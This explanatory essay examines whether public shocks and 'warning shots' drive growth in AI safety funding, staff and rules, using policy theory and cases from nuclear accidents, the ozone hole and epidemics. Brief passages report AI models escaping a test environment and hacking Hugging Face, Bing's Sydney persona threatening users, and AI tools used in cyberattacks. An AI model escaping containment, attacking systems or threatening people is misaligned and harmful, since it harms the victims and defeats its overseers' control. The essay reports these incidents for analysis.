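# Salience shocks and warning shots as causes of surges in attention to AI safety

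## What are salience shocks and warning shots?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. Some researchers study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, build controls to contain models that misbehave, or work on laws and standards for companies that train AI models. This work requires money, skilled staff and political support.

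Those supplies have sometimes jumped after public events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But growth after an event may have other causes, and whether effort on AI safety depends on such events or grows steadily without them is an open question.

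The answer matters for planning. If growth is steady, extending the trend of the past few years gives a rough estimate of how many researchers there will be in 2030. This doesn't work if growth is driven by events, because the number then depends on whether a suitable event happens, how soon, and what people conclude from it.

Some people in AI policy already count on such events. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht describes advocates who pitch proposals that have no political chance today. When challenged, they answer that a "wake-up call" is coming, an AI-driven event that will create the kind of political interest their proposal needs. Leicht thinks they are wrong to rely on it. To judge that disagreement, one has to know what sort of event the advocates have in mind, but the terms for such events are not well defined. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases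 from other technologies, lists half a dozen overlapping terms, including "trigger event" and "Sputnik moment", and notes that people use them inconsistently. Four of these terms are worth distinguishing.

### Four terms

A *salience shock* is a public event that makes many people pay attention to AI risk within days or weeks, whether or not it harms anyone. The release of ChatGPT was one that involved no accident. People tried the product and saw for themselves what a language model could do. According to AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, the release raised public awareness of AI, and a significant increase in focus on AI safety followed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.)

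People can also try to produce a salience shock deliberately, as the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, did when it organised the 2023 statement. The statement's force came from its signatories' names, released all at once, rather than from an accident or a new finding. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* recounts that when a market on the prediction platform Manifold revealed the statement more than a week early, the Center asked for the market to be deleted because it feared the leak would weaken the statement's impact.

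A *warning shot* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm that is limited but shows that much worse is possible. Many people applied the label to the July 2026 incident within days. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, calling it "a clear warning shot". It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, who stressed that nobody had intended the attack, that no human was in the loop, and that it did real harm. ChatGPT's release had none of these features and instead showed people what AI could do when it worked.

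For AI, a *fire alarm* is a signal that makes it common knowledge that the danger is real, so that acting on it is socially acceptable. Yudkowsky (2017) introduced the term in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* using a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky attributes this to each person hiding their worry so as not to look panicky, then glancing round and seeing everybody else looking calm. Most fire alarms turn out to be false, so hearing one is less reason to believe in a fire than seeing smoke is. But everyone hears the alarm and knows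 that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

Such a signal need not involve any harm. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would count if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, having earlier mastered chess and Go, but no such agreement was in place. Yudkowsky argued that there is no agreed threshold and probably won't be one until it is too late. The researcher Katja Grace doubts the whole analogy because people often ignore real fire alarms, and groups have plenty of other ways to get over the embarrassment of seeming afraid.

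Political scientists have an older term, *focusing event*. John Kingdon coined it in 1984 for something that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda, such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, narrowed the term. *During Disaster*, by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), gives the resulting definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause or reveal possible harm concentrated in a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 meets this definition, and it ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 doesn't qualify, although it had killed over two million people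 by the time they wrote, because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread everywhere, and it unfolded over months.

ChatGPT's release fails this test too, because whatever harm it foreshadowed did not fall on any particular community. The 2023 statement also fails. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) reserves the term for events that the main players cannot plan in advance for their own advantage, and the statement was entirely planned. The July 2026 incident comes much closer, since it was sudden and had an identifiable victim.

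### "There has been no warning shot"

*Warning shot* is the most confusing of the four terms because its users disagree about how bad the event must be and what must happen afterwards.

Definitions of "warning shot" differ on how much harm the event involves. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* defines it as a dangerous event that sparks concern about risks from advanced AI, though some people, according to a footnote, reserve the term for disasters such as mass death. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Warning shot* defines it more strictly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of extinction or something as final) by making people more worried about future catastrophes. The entry uses "warning sign" for an event of any size that raises concern. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the phrase implies nothing bad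 happened that time. When soldiers at a checkpoint fire on a car and kill the people in it, nobody calls that a warning shot. An AI disaster that killed a million people could therefore be a warning shot by the wiki's definition but not by Gwern's.

Other definitions are based on how people react to an event rather than the harm it causes. Under one that has circulated on AI safety forums, a warning shot is convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. A question on Manifold, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, required a single event to make several major AI organisations turn sharply towards alignment work at the same time. Several smaller events that together caused the same change would not count. Traders at one point put the chance of such a warning shot at 18%.

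If an event counts as a warning shot only once it has changed people's minds, then warning shots change minds by definition, and no historical evidence could show otherwise. Gwern makes a similar complaint, writing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so a sceptic who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot hasn't said what evidence would convince them.

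Birkland avoided the same difficulty with disasters by defining *potential* focusing events, which a researcher can identify by features of the event itself, such as the number of deaths or the value of the damage. The researcher then separately measures how much attention the event drew over the following two years or so. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis, similarly says that a warning shot may occur without succeeding, where success means that effective action follows. It lists eight conditions for success. The event has to be likely, early enough to use, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody has to have a workable policy ready.

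Defining a warning shot as an event whose limited harm shows that much worse is possible follows Birkland's approach, because it leaves open how people react. Somebody still has to judge what an event shows. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Sydney had no means of carrying out the threats, so people found them funny, and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Failed attempts by weak systems will usually look like a joke or a bug, which makes it harder for early failures to persuade people.

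The claim that there has been no AI warning shot is true if the term requires a global catastrophe, but it was false well before July 2026 if the term requires only a dangerous event that worries people. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists earlier candidates. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Over the following winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and took hundreds of millions of records. According to the essay, nearly everyone ignored these events or soon forgot them. Someone who believes there were no warning shots before July 2026 may well agree on every fact with someone who believes there were several, all wasted.

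Even people who agree that the July incident was a warning shot disagree about what it warned of. Hobbhahn took it as a reason to worry about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their makers' wishes and that nobody can stop. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) drew a lesson for the defenders of hospitals, utilities and banks. A more skeptical article in Lawfare granted that something real had happened but classed OpenAI's response, along with the earlier open letters on extinction, as what the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype. This is criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims without question and so also serves as advertising. These readings call for different remedies, and counting how many people used the phrase "warning shot" would not distinguish between the first two.

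### Attention and resources

*Safety resources* are the people, money, research output and public institutions devoted to reducing severe risks from advanced AI. Analysts usually count the people in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. The money comes from foundations, companies and governments. Research output means papers, as well as tests and tools that a company can run on its models. The institutions include AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes how several countries founded such institutes and then linked them in an international network. Binding rules can add to these resources by obliging a company to spend money and staff time on safety that it would otherwise have spent on something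 else.

Attention is not on that list, so a newspaper reader's two weeks of worry about AI would not count. Guest (2023), in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, defines a risk awareness moment as the point after which concern is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies may need only their leaders to be worried, while a national law needs officials and perhaps voters to be worried. Guest gives three reasons why worried people may still not act: the measures may be too hard to put in place quickly, governments may not trust one another to keep a bargain, and people who come to see how dangerous AI could be often also see how useful it could be, and may decide to take the risk.

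Kingdon's account of policymaking helps to explain why law in particular does not always follow surges in attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the account as three independent streams running at once in the political system: problems that people have noticed, proposals, and politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups want and the national mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which a proposal can pass because attention, a ready solution and political will coincide. A shock acts mainly on the problem stream, so the window may never open if nobody has drafted a workable bill or the party in power dislikes regulation.

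School shootings in the United States are the standard example of attention that doesn't lead to law. They repeatedly fill the agenda but seldom change policy because, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, the issue is so divisive that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also find that many laws passed after disasters give existing institutions more money without examining whether those institutions work, so spending rises without any learning. AI safety budgets could surge in the same way, with no one checking whether the institutions they fund are effective.

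The parts also move at different speeds. Attention can rise in days. A foundation might enlarge its budget within months, but it cannot produce experienced researchers that quickly, and a legislature may take years or do nothing. The *response lag* is the time between an event and the useful work, spending or rules that follow from it, and it will differ for each kind of resource. Kahn and Forlini reported in July 2026 that most governments had still balked at mandatory safeguards for advanced AI, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Resources can also grow without any attention. If a foundation expands its grants because of a decision it made three years ago, and a shock occurs in the same month, the shock will look like the cause.

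Matching events to growth is even harder because there is no agreed definition of an event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that even "AI incident" has no consistent definition across the bodies that collect and analyse incidents, which limits how far anyone can compare them.

Much of the interest in this question comes from the *leverage argument*, the claim that work done now matters most if AI comes soon, because a later arrival would leave time for many more people and much more money to enter the field. The argument depends on an AI timeline (an estimate of when AI will be able to transform or endanger the world) and on how fast safety resources would grow in the meantime, with or without a shock.

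## How have shocks led to money, staff and rules in other fields?

The history of AI safety is too short to show how much lasting effort a shock usually produces, but other fields have a longer record. Political scientists have spent half a century asking why governments suddenly take up a problem they had ignored, and what remains once they lose interest. Their theories differ on how large the response will be, how long it will last and how much it depends on earlier preparation. The aftermaths of several famous accidents and epidemics provide a rough test of these theories.

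### Theories of sudden attention

The oldest and most pessimistic of these theories comes from *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), which argued that American attention to most domestic problems goes through a cycle. At first, a few experts or interest groups are alarmed but hardly anyone else is, although conditions are usually worse then than when the public notices. Then a series of dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms the public and makes people euphorically confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. Next, people learn what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Cars cause smog, for instance, but people want to keep their cars. Interest declines as people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem takes over the headlines. After that, the old problem gets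 less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs predicted that attention to a problem will be brief but have lasting effects. Agencies and programmes founded at the peak "almost always persist", he wrote, and a problem that has been through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention and effort than it had before. Preparation plays no part in his cycle, and he did not forecast how much money or legislation an alarm will produce, though the stage at which people discover the cost implies that there will be too little whenever a real solution is expensive.

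Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded during the War on Poverty of the 1960s and still existed in 1972, although poverty had faded as an issue. Congress replaced it in 1975 with another agency, which closed in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme that the office had launched, outlived both. Political scientists later compared the cycle with the history of US federal organisations. They found that organisational activity in a field peaked during or just after the height of public concern, and that governments usually went on to replace the bodies they had first set up. Programmes may therefore be a better measure of a shock's lasting effects than agencies.

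Preparation matters most in Kingdon's theory, in which problems, proposals and politics run as separate streams that must meet before policy changes. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that a proposal usually has to exist before the shock because a serious one takes years to develop, and attention moves to another problem before then. Specialists have to rework the proposal, a process Kingdon called "softening", until it is technically feasible, its cost is tolerable, and their colleagues, the public and elected officials can accept it. Meanwhile, advocates circulate papers, testify at hearings and draft bills, and then, in Kingdon's words, they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Some are conspicuous, like lobbyists, but Brookings notes that others are analysts and academics whom the public never sees.

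In Kingdon's theory, therefore, the size of the response depends on what advocates have ready when the shock comes. A disaster can produce a major law if a bill is already finished and the government is friendly, but it produces very little if there is no workable proposal. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon also thought that even a major event would not hold attention on a crowded agenda unless it reinforced a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only once they know somebody has a solution.

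This theory is too easy to apply after the event. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the complaint that its users often fail to define or measure its main concepts. A researcher who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find a proposal that was ready and a favourable political mood. If no law passed, the researcher can conclude that one of these was missing. The theory is much more useful if someone writes down before the event which proposals are ready and who would vote for them.

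Birkland's work on disasters is easier to test because it starts from features of the event. Most disasters bring a rise in press and political attention, but many lead to no policy change. DeLeo and colleagues list what makes some more powerful than others. It helps if the disaster is severe, if an account of it points to a particular remedy, and if an agency and a body of law already cover the problem. Suddenness also helps, because officials who can say that nobody could have foreseen the event can blame chance rather than their own failure to prevent it. This presumably makes it easier for them to support reform. Officials who had received repeated warnings would find it harder to blame chance.

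Birkland is more hopeful than Downs about lasting effects. Attention fades, but a law passed in the meantime can change practice permanently, as happened with airport security around the world after the attacks of September 11, 2001. However, DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, while accumulated experience of the same problem over several events did. The review *Focusing Events* stresses that the effects of such events vary over time and between policy areas.

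Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focused less on events than on the system those events affect. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for what became their best-known book, they described research on eight American issues over the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. Policy on these issues changed slowly for long periods, then very fast in short bursts.

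Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) set out the mechanism in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to communities of specialists. Sometimes a single interest dominates such a community and has a *policy monopoly*, which lasts as long as the public has a favourable image of what it does. In the 1950s, for example, the public associated nuclear power with electricity "too cheap to meter", and few outsiders interfered. If the image worsens, politicians and agencies that had kept out of the issue begin to claim a say in it. Each newcomer attracts others, and they rewrite the rules. When public attention fades, a community of specialists takes over the issue again, but the new rules and institutions stay.

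According to this theory, the size of an event is a poor guide to the size of the response. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand that grows grain by grain. Most grains do nothing, but occasionally one no bigger than the others sets off a landslide. Pressure has to build up beforehand, and it is hard to measure from outside. Even with that pressure, they say, reaching the top of the agenda does not guarantee major change.

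Crime policy shows how much money a burst of attention can release. Until the late 1960s, the US federal government played a modest part in fighting crime. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together, while crime itself was rising and riots swept many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972, after adjusting for inflation. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three kinds of attention started the rise, because each increased the others. If that is true of one of the best-documented bursts of attention in American policy, there is little hope of working out exactly how much of a younger field's growth each event caused.

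### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by faulty equipment and operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the cooling failure.

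The response to the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 was far out of proportion to the physical harm. President Carter appointed a commission, whose report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul operator training, emergency planning and the way it thought about human error. By December the industry had founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute set standards, inspected plants and compared their performance, so managers of a badly run plant had to answer to their peers. The response lag for creating the institute was nine months, and the institute lasted.

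Much of the American nuclear industry's decline after Three Mile Island might have happened without the accident. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and regulators approved no new commercial ones until 2012. But Baumgartner and Jones date the public's turn against nuclear power to about the mid-1970s, several years before the accident, and orders for new American reactors had also collapsed before it. The industry was already losing its protection when the accident happened, as their theory would predict for a small event with large consequences.

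The accident drew plenty of interest abroad. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and other countries reviewed their own training and emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, re-examined its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending teams to inspect plants whose governments invited them. The accident did not lead to a treaty; radiation had not crossed a border, and the United States could fix the failures by itself.

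The Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Soviet authorities initially evacuated about 116,000 people, and another 210,000 had to move later. The authorities tried to hide the accident and admitted it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation two days later and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. Within five months of the explosion, governments had agreed on two binding conventions through the IAEA. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could reach them, and the other sets up a system of emergency assistance.

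Governments rarely write treaties that fast. Negotiations over the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years, and even the treaty banning landmines, whose backers avoided the usual slow procedures, took 14 months. When the Chernobyl accident happened, the IAEA already had technical experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union as a member. Without such a body, governments would first have had to argue about who should host the talks.

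The conventions were also adopted quickly partly because they required little of states. They covered the response to an accident but did not regulate how reactors were designed or run. States did not adopt a binding convention on nuclear safety until 1994. A new World Association of Nuclear Operators did much of the practical work on prevention, copying the inspections and comparisons that American plants had adopted after Three Mile Island. That accident had thus produced a model that nobody used internationally until Chernobyl created the demand. This sequence fits both Kingdon's point about ready solutions and the finding that experience accumulates over several events.

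The Fukushima accident of 2011 shows that severity alone does not produce new international rules. It received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One explanation is that the political pressure was weaker. Another is that the conventions written after Chernobyl were already in force, so fewer new rules were needed. National policy changed more in some countries. Japan took its reactors offline, most of them for years, and Germany decided to close its own permanently. Whether Fukushima counts as a turning point therefore depends on whether one looks at national energy policy or international law.

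### The ozone hole

The most successful case came from scientific findings rather than an accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The expected harm was mainly extra skin cancer in the future. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, committing them to cut production. Every country has since ratified it, and the world has eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

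The treaty came two years after the discovery of the hole and 13 years after the first scientific warning, and much of the work was done before the discovery. The UN Environment Programme had spent those earlier years building a forum for negotiation, and governments had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer two months before the scientists published their discovery. DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, switched from opposing regulation to supporting it because it came to expect that it could sell substitutes at a profit. The Reagan administration, which disliked regulation in general, ended up championing a strong treaty, partly because the evidence had convinced Secretary of State George Shultz. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the Environment Programme, brokered the compromises. The treaty began with modest cuts that its members could tighten later, and it restricted trade with countries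 that stayed out.

All this makes it hard to say how much the discovery of the ozone hole contributed. It made the problem vivid, but negotiations were under way before anybody knew the hole existed, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when governments signed the Protocol in September 1987. A reasonable reading is that the shock sped up and strengthened an agreement that was already possible. Kingdon's theory suggests that the same discovery would have produced much less in 1976, when there were no substitutes on offer and no forum for talks.

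The Montreal Protocol also looks like an exception to Downs's cycle. People did discover that the solution required some sacrifice, but it turned out to be small, because most consumers could switch to a new refrigerator or spray can without noticing a difference. Downs acknowledged that technology sometimes removes a problem without great sacrifice, though he thought Americans expected this far too often.

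### Three epidemics

Disease ought to be the best case for learning from warnings, since outbreaks recur and people everywhere are exposed to them. The SARS outbreak of 2003 spread quickly between continents, and international cooperation contained it within four months. It killed fairly few people, but two years later governments made a useful revision to the International Health Regulations, which strengthened the duty to report outbreaks and gave the World Health Organization (WHO) more authority.

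The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 was much deadlier but changed much less. It killed thousands of people within months. Critics faulted the WHO for declaring an international emergency very late. Experts said that outbreaks like this one should have served as wake-up calls, but these outbreaks led to no new binding agreement. Nobody doubted that the epidemic was real or that another would come, and an international body responsible for epidemics already existed, so ignorance cannot fully explain why so little changed.

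COVID-19 then did too much harm to count as a mere warning. DeLeo and colleagues measured its effect on attention by counting references to several epidemic diseases in the *New York Times* and in speeches in Congress from 1995 to 2020, and estimating how much each count rose with the number of cases. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both. However, they did not find that policymakers had learned much from it that would help with similar hazards. The pandemic was still going on when they did the study, which gave them little time to observe any learning, but the later record is also mixed.

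During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers shared genetic data as they collected it and developed vaccines in record time. But COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines fairly between countries, fell short because rich countries had secured most of the early supply, and it closed at the end of 2023. Rules took longest. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The treaty is legally binding, but the WHO has no direct power to enforce it, the United States stayed out, and governments put off the hardest question, which was how to share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

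COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet it led to a slower and weaker agreement than the ozone hole, which had no identifiable victims. Part of the reason is that the pandemic exhausted governments. By the time they had time to negotiate, the urgency was fading and relations between the United States and China had worsened, partly because of the argument over where the virus came from.

The epidemics also suggest that a problem can reach the top of the agenda without a single dramatic day if it gets worse quickly enough. COVID-19 does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues accept that bad figures can accumulate so fast that they affect politicians much as a sudden disaster would. They give the 2014 Ebola epidemic and the 2009 swine flu as examples.

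### When do warning shots lead to international agreements?

One historical comparison, written with AI in mind, uses several of these cases to examine why some warning shots led to treaties and others did not. It defines "warning shot" more broadly than usual, as any event that makes extreme future risks salient, so a scientific discovery can count even if nothing has gone wrong. Its cases had to be well documented, distinct as events and already familiar from debates about AI governance, and they had to differ in how much cooperation followed.

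According to the comparison, agreement is more likely under five conditions: a body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and somebody has a solution ready. The four main cases compare roughly as follows.

| Case | Existing body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Solution ready | International result |
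|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | IAEA | Yes | No | Little reason to cooperate | Mostly domestic | Voluntary inspections |
| Chernobyl | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes, under pressure | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Ozone hole | UN Environment Programme | Strongly suspected | Yes | Yes, after DuPont's change of side | Yes | Binding cuts in two years |
| COVID-19 | WHO | Origin disputed | Yes | No | In part | Treaty after five years, without enforcement |

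The pattern is plausible, but four cases are too few to establish it. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and at most four of those combinations appear here. Chernobyl and the ozone hole met nearly all the conditions, so the comparison cannot show which ones mattered or whether three would have been enough. Comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl does not isolate the effect of harm across borders, because the two accidents also differed in how much radiation was released and which government was to blame.

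Hindsight is also a problem, especially for the condition about interests. At the start of 1986, few people would have described the Soviet Union and the West as aligned on nuclear matters, and in 1984 hardly anyone would have expected the Reagan administration to lead on an environmental treaty. The alignment is visible now because the treaties exist. A forecaster who had applied the same checklist beforehand might well have marked both cases as unfavourable. The comparison presents its conditions only as a rough map, with the caveat that they cannot predict outcomes.

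Choosing familiar cases also exaggerates how often shocks lead to money, staff or rules. People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because so much followed from them. Accidents that led to nothing tend to drop out of debates about governance, but a failure rate can't be calculated without them. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to take every event of a given kind above some threshold of harm, such as all oil spills over a certain size, and record what happened after each. The result would apply only to that kind of event, and people disagree about whether AI resembles any of these older dangers.

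A few well-chosen cases can still refute a sweeping claim. Ebola shows that a deadly disaster with a known cause, spreading between countries, doesn't guarantee a new treaty. The ozone hole shows that governments can act without visible victims. Case studies can also trace how something happened, and the IAEA's part in the summer of 1986 is more convincing as history than as one data point in a comparison of cases.

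How much a shock seems to achieve also depends on the outcome measured. Three Mile Island had little effect on international agreements, but it changed how the whole American nuclear power industry trained its staff and inspected its plants. Treaties are the wrong measure, and probably too demanding a one, for predicting whether a shock will produce researchers, budgets or domestic rules.

### Acting before the disaster

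If governments sometimes act without a shock, they can choose not to wait for one. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. In 1944, a year before anyone had tested a bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned the US government that using the bomb without notice would make an arms race harder to prevent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and inspect for violations. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

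Atomic scientists worked out the danger of nuclear weapons from theory, without an accident to prompt them, and drafted serious proposals years before most people had heard of the problem. None of the proposals became a binding agreement. Only the wartime efforts came before any disaster, since the Baruch Plan followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1946 nobody could doubt what the weapon did, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other enough to reach an agreement. The demonstration of the danger may even have made the Soviet Union keener to have a bomb.

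Some of the later agreements on nuclear weapons followed a crisis. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and the first agreement limiting strategic weapons in 1972. The sequence suggests that the crisis made governments more willing to compromise. But talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, so here too a proposal existed before the crisis.

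The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 are clearer examples of countries agreeing to binding rules before a catastrophe had happened in the place concerned. The first banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and the second banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The conditions were easy, though, because neither treaty required a major power to give up a weapon it already relied on. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to eventually surrender its bombs and the Soviet Union to stop trying to build one.

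## What did ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statement set off, and what lasted?

Governments have already built AI institutions in one rapid burst. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no government had a body dedicated to testing advanced AI models. By 2 November 2023, Britain had one and the United States had promised another. There were many product launches, open letters and speeches in between, but no disaster. These events were so close together that almost any decision came shortly after one of them. The dates therefore can't show what caused each decision, but they do rule out some popular explanations.

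### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

ChatGPT increased public knowledge of AI far more than it advanced the technology. OpenAI had been selling developers access to closely related models for months, and ChatGPT made one available through a free chat window. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users about two months after its release. Microsoft and Google rushed to release rivals, and on 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a clearly stronger model.

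Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major lab paused. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but that he no longer thought so. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

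| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | UK government announces a taskforce on large AI models |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 April | UK government gives its taskforce £100 million |
| 1 May | Hinton announces his departure from Google |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI labs |
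| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 5 July | OpenAI founds its Superalignment team |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Park summit; US and UK announce safety institutes |

These events were not independent. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold. Hinton changed his mind partly because the new models worked so well, and his name then gave the extinction statement much of its force. Crediting each event separately would therefore count the effect of ChatGPT and its successors several times.

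### What the order of events rules out

The extinction statement cannot explain the British taskforce or its first £100 million. Ministers announced the taskforce on 13 March in an update to their foreign and defence policy, one day before GPT-4 came out and before the pause letter. The UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the money five weeks before the extinction statement. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentions the pause letter as background, but the letter could have influenced only the funding, not the decision to create the taskforce.

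The timing does fit ChatGPT as a cause. The press release mentions it twice, and UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* describes the new body as a response to growing awareness of, and concern about, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. But the government's plan at this stage had little to do with catastrophe. The money was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capabilities and faster economic growth. They also promised work on safety and reliability, mainly on the grounds that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust. Pieters (2023) concluded the next day, in the effective altruism forum post *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, that the main motive appeared to be growth.

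Britain's safety institute began as industrial policy, and its purpose changed between April and the autumn. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth as chair. He was a technology investor who had called for the race towards "God-like AI" to slow down in an April essay in the *Financial Times*. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, still promised growth but also quoted Sunak on a duty to future generations to develop AI safely. By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main job was to assess the risks of the most advanced models. According to an article in PoliticsHome, the reasoning was that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that governments had so far lacked the skills to check companies' models themselves.

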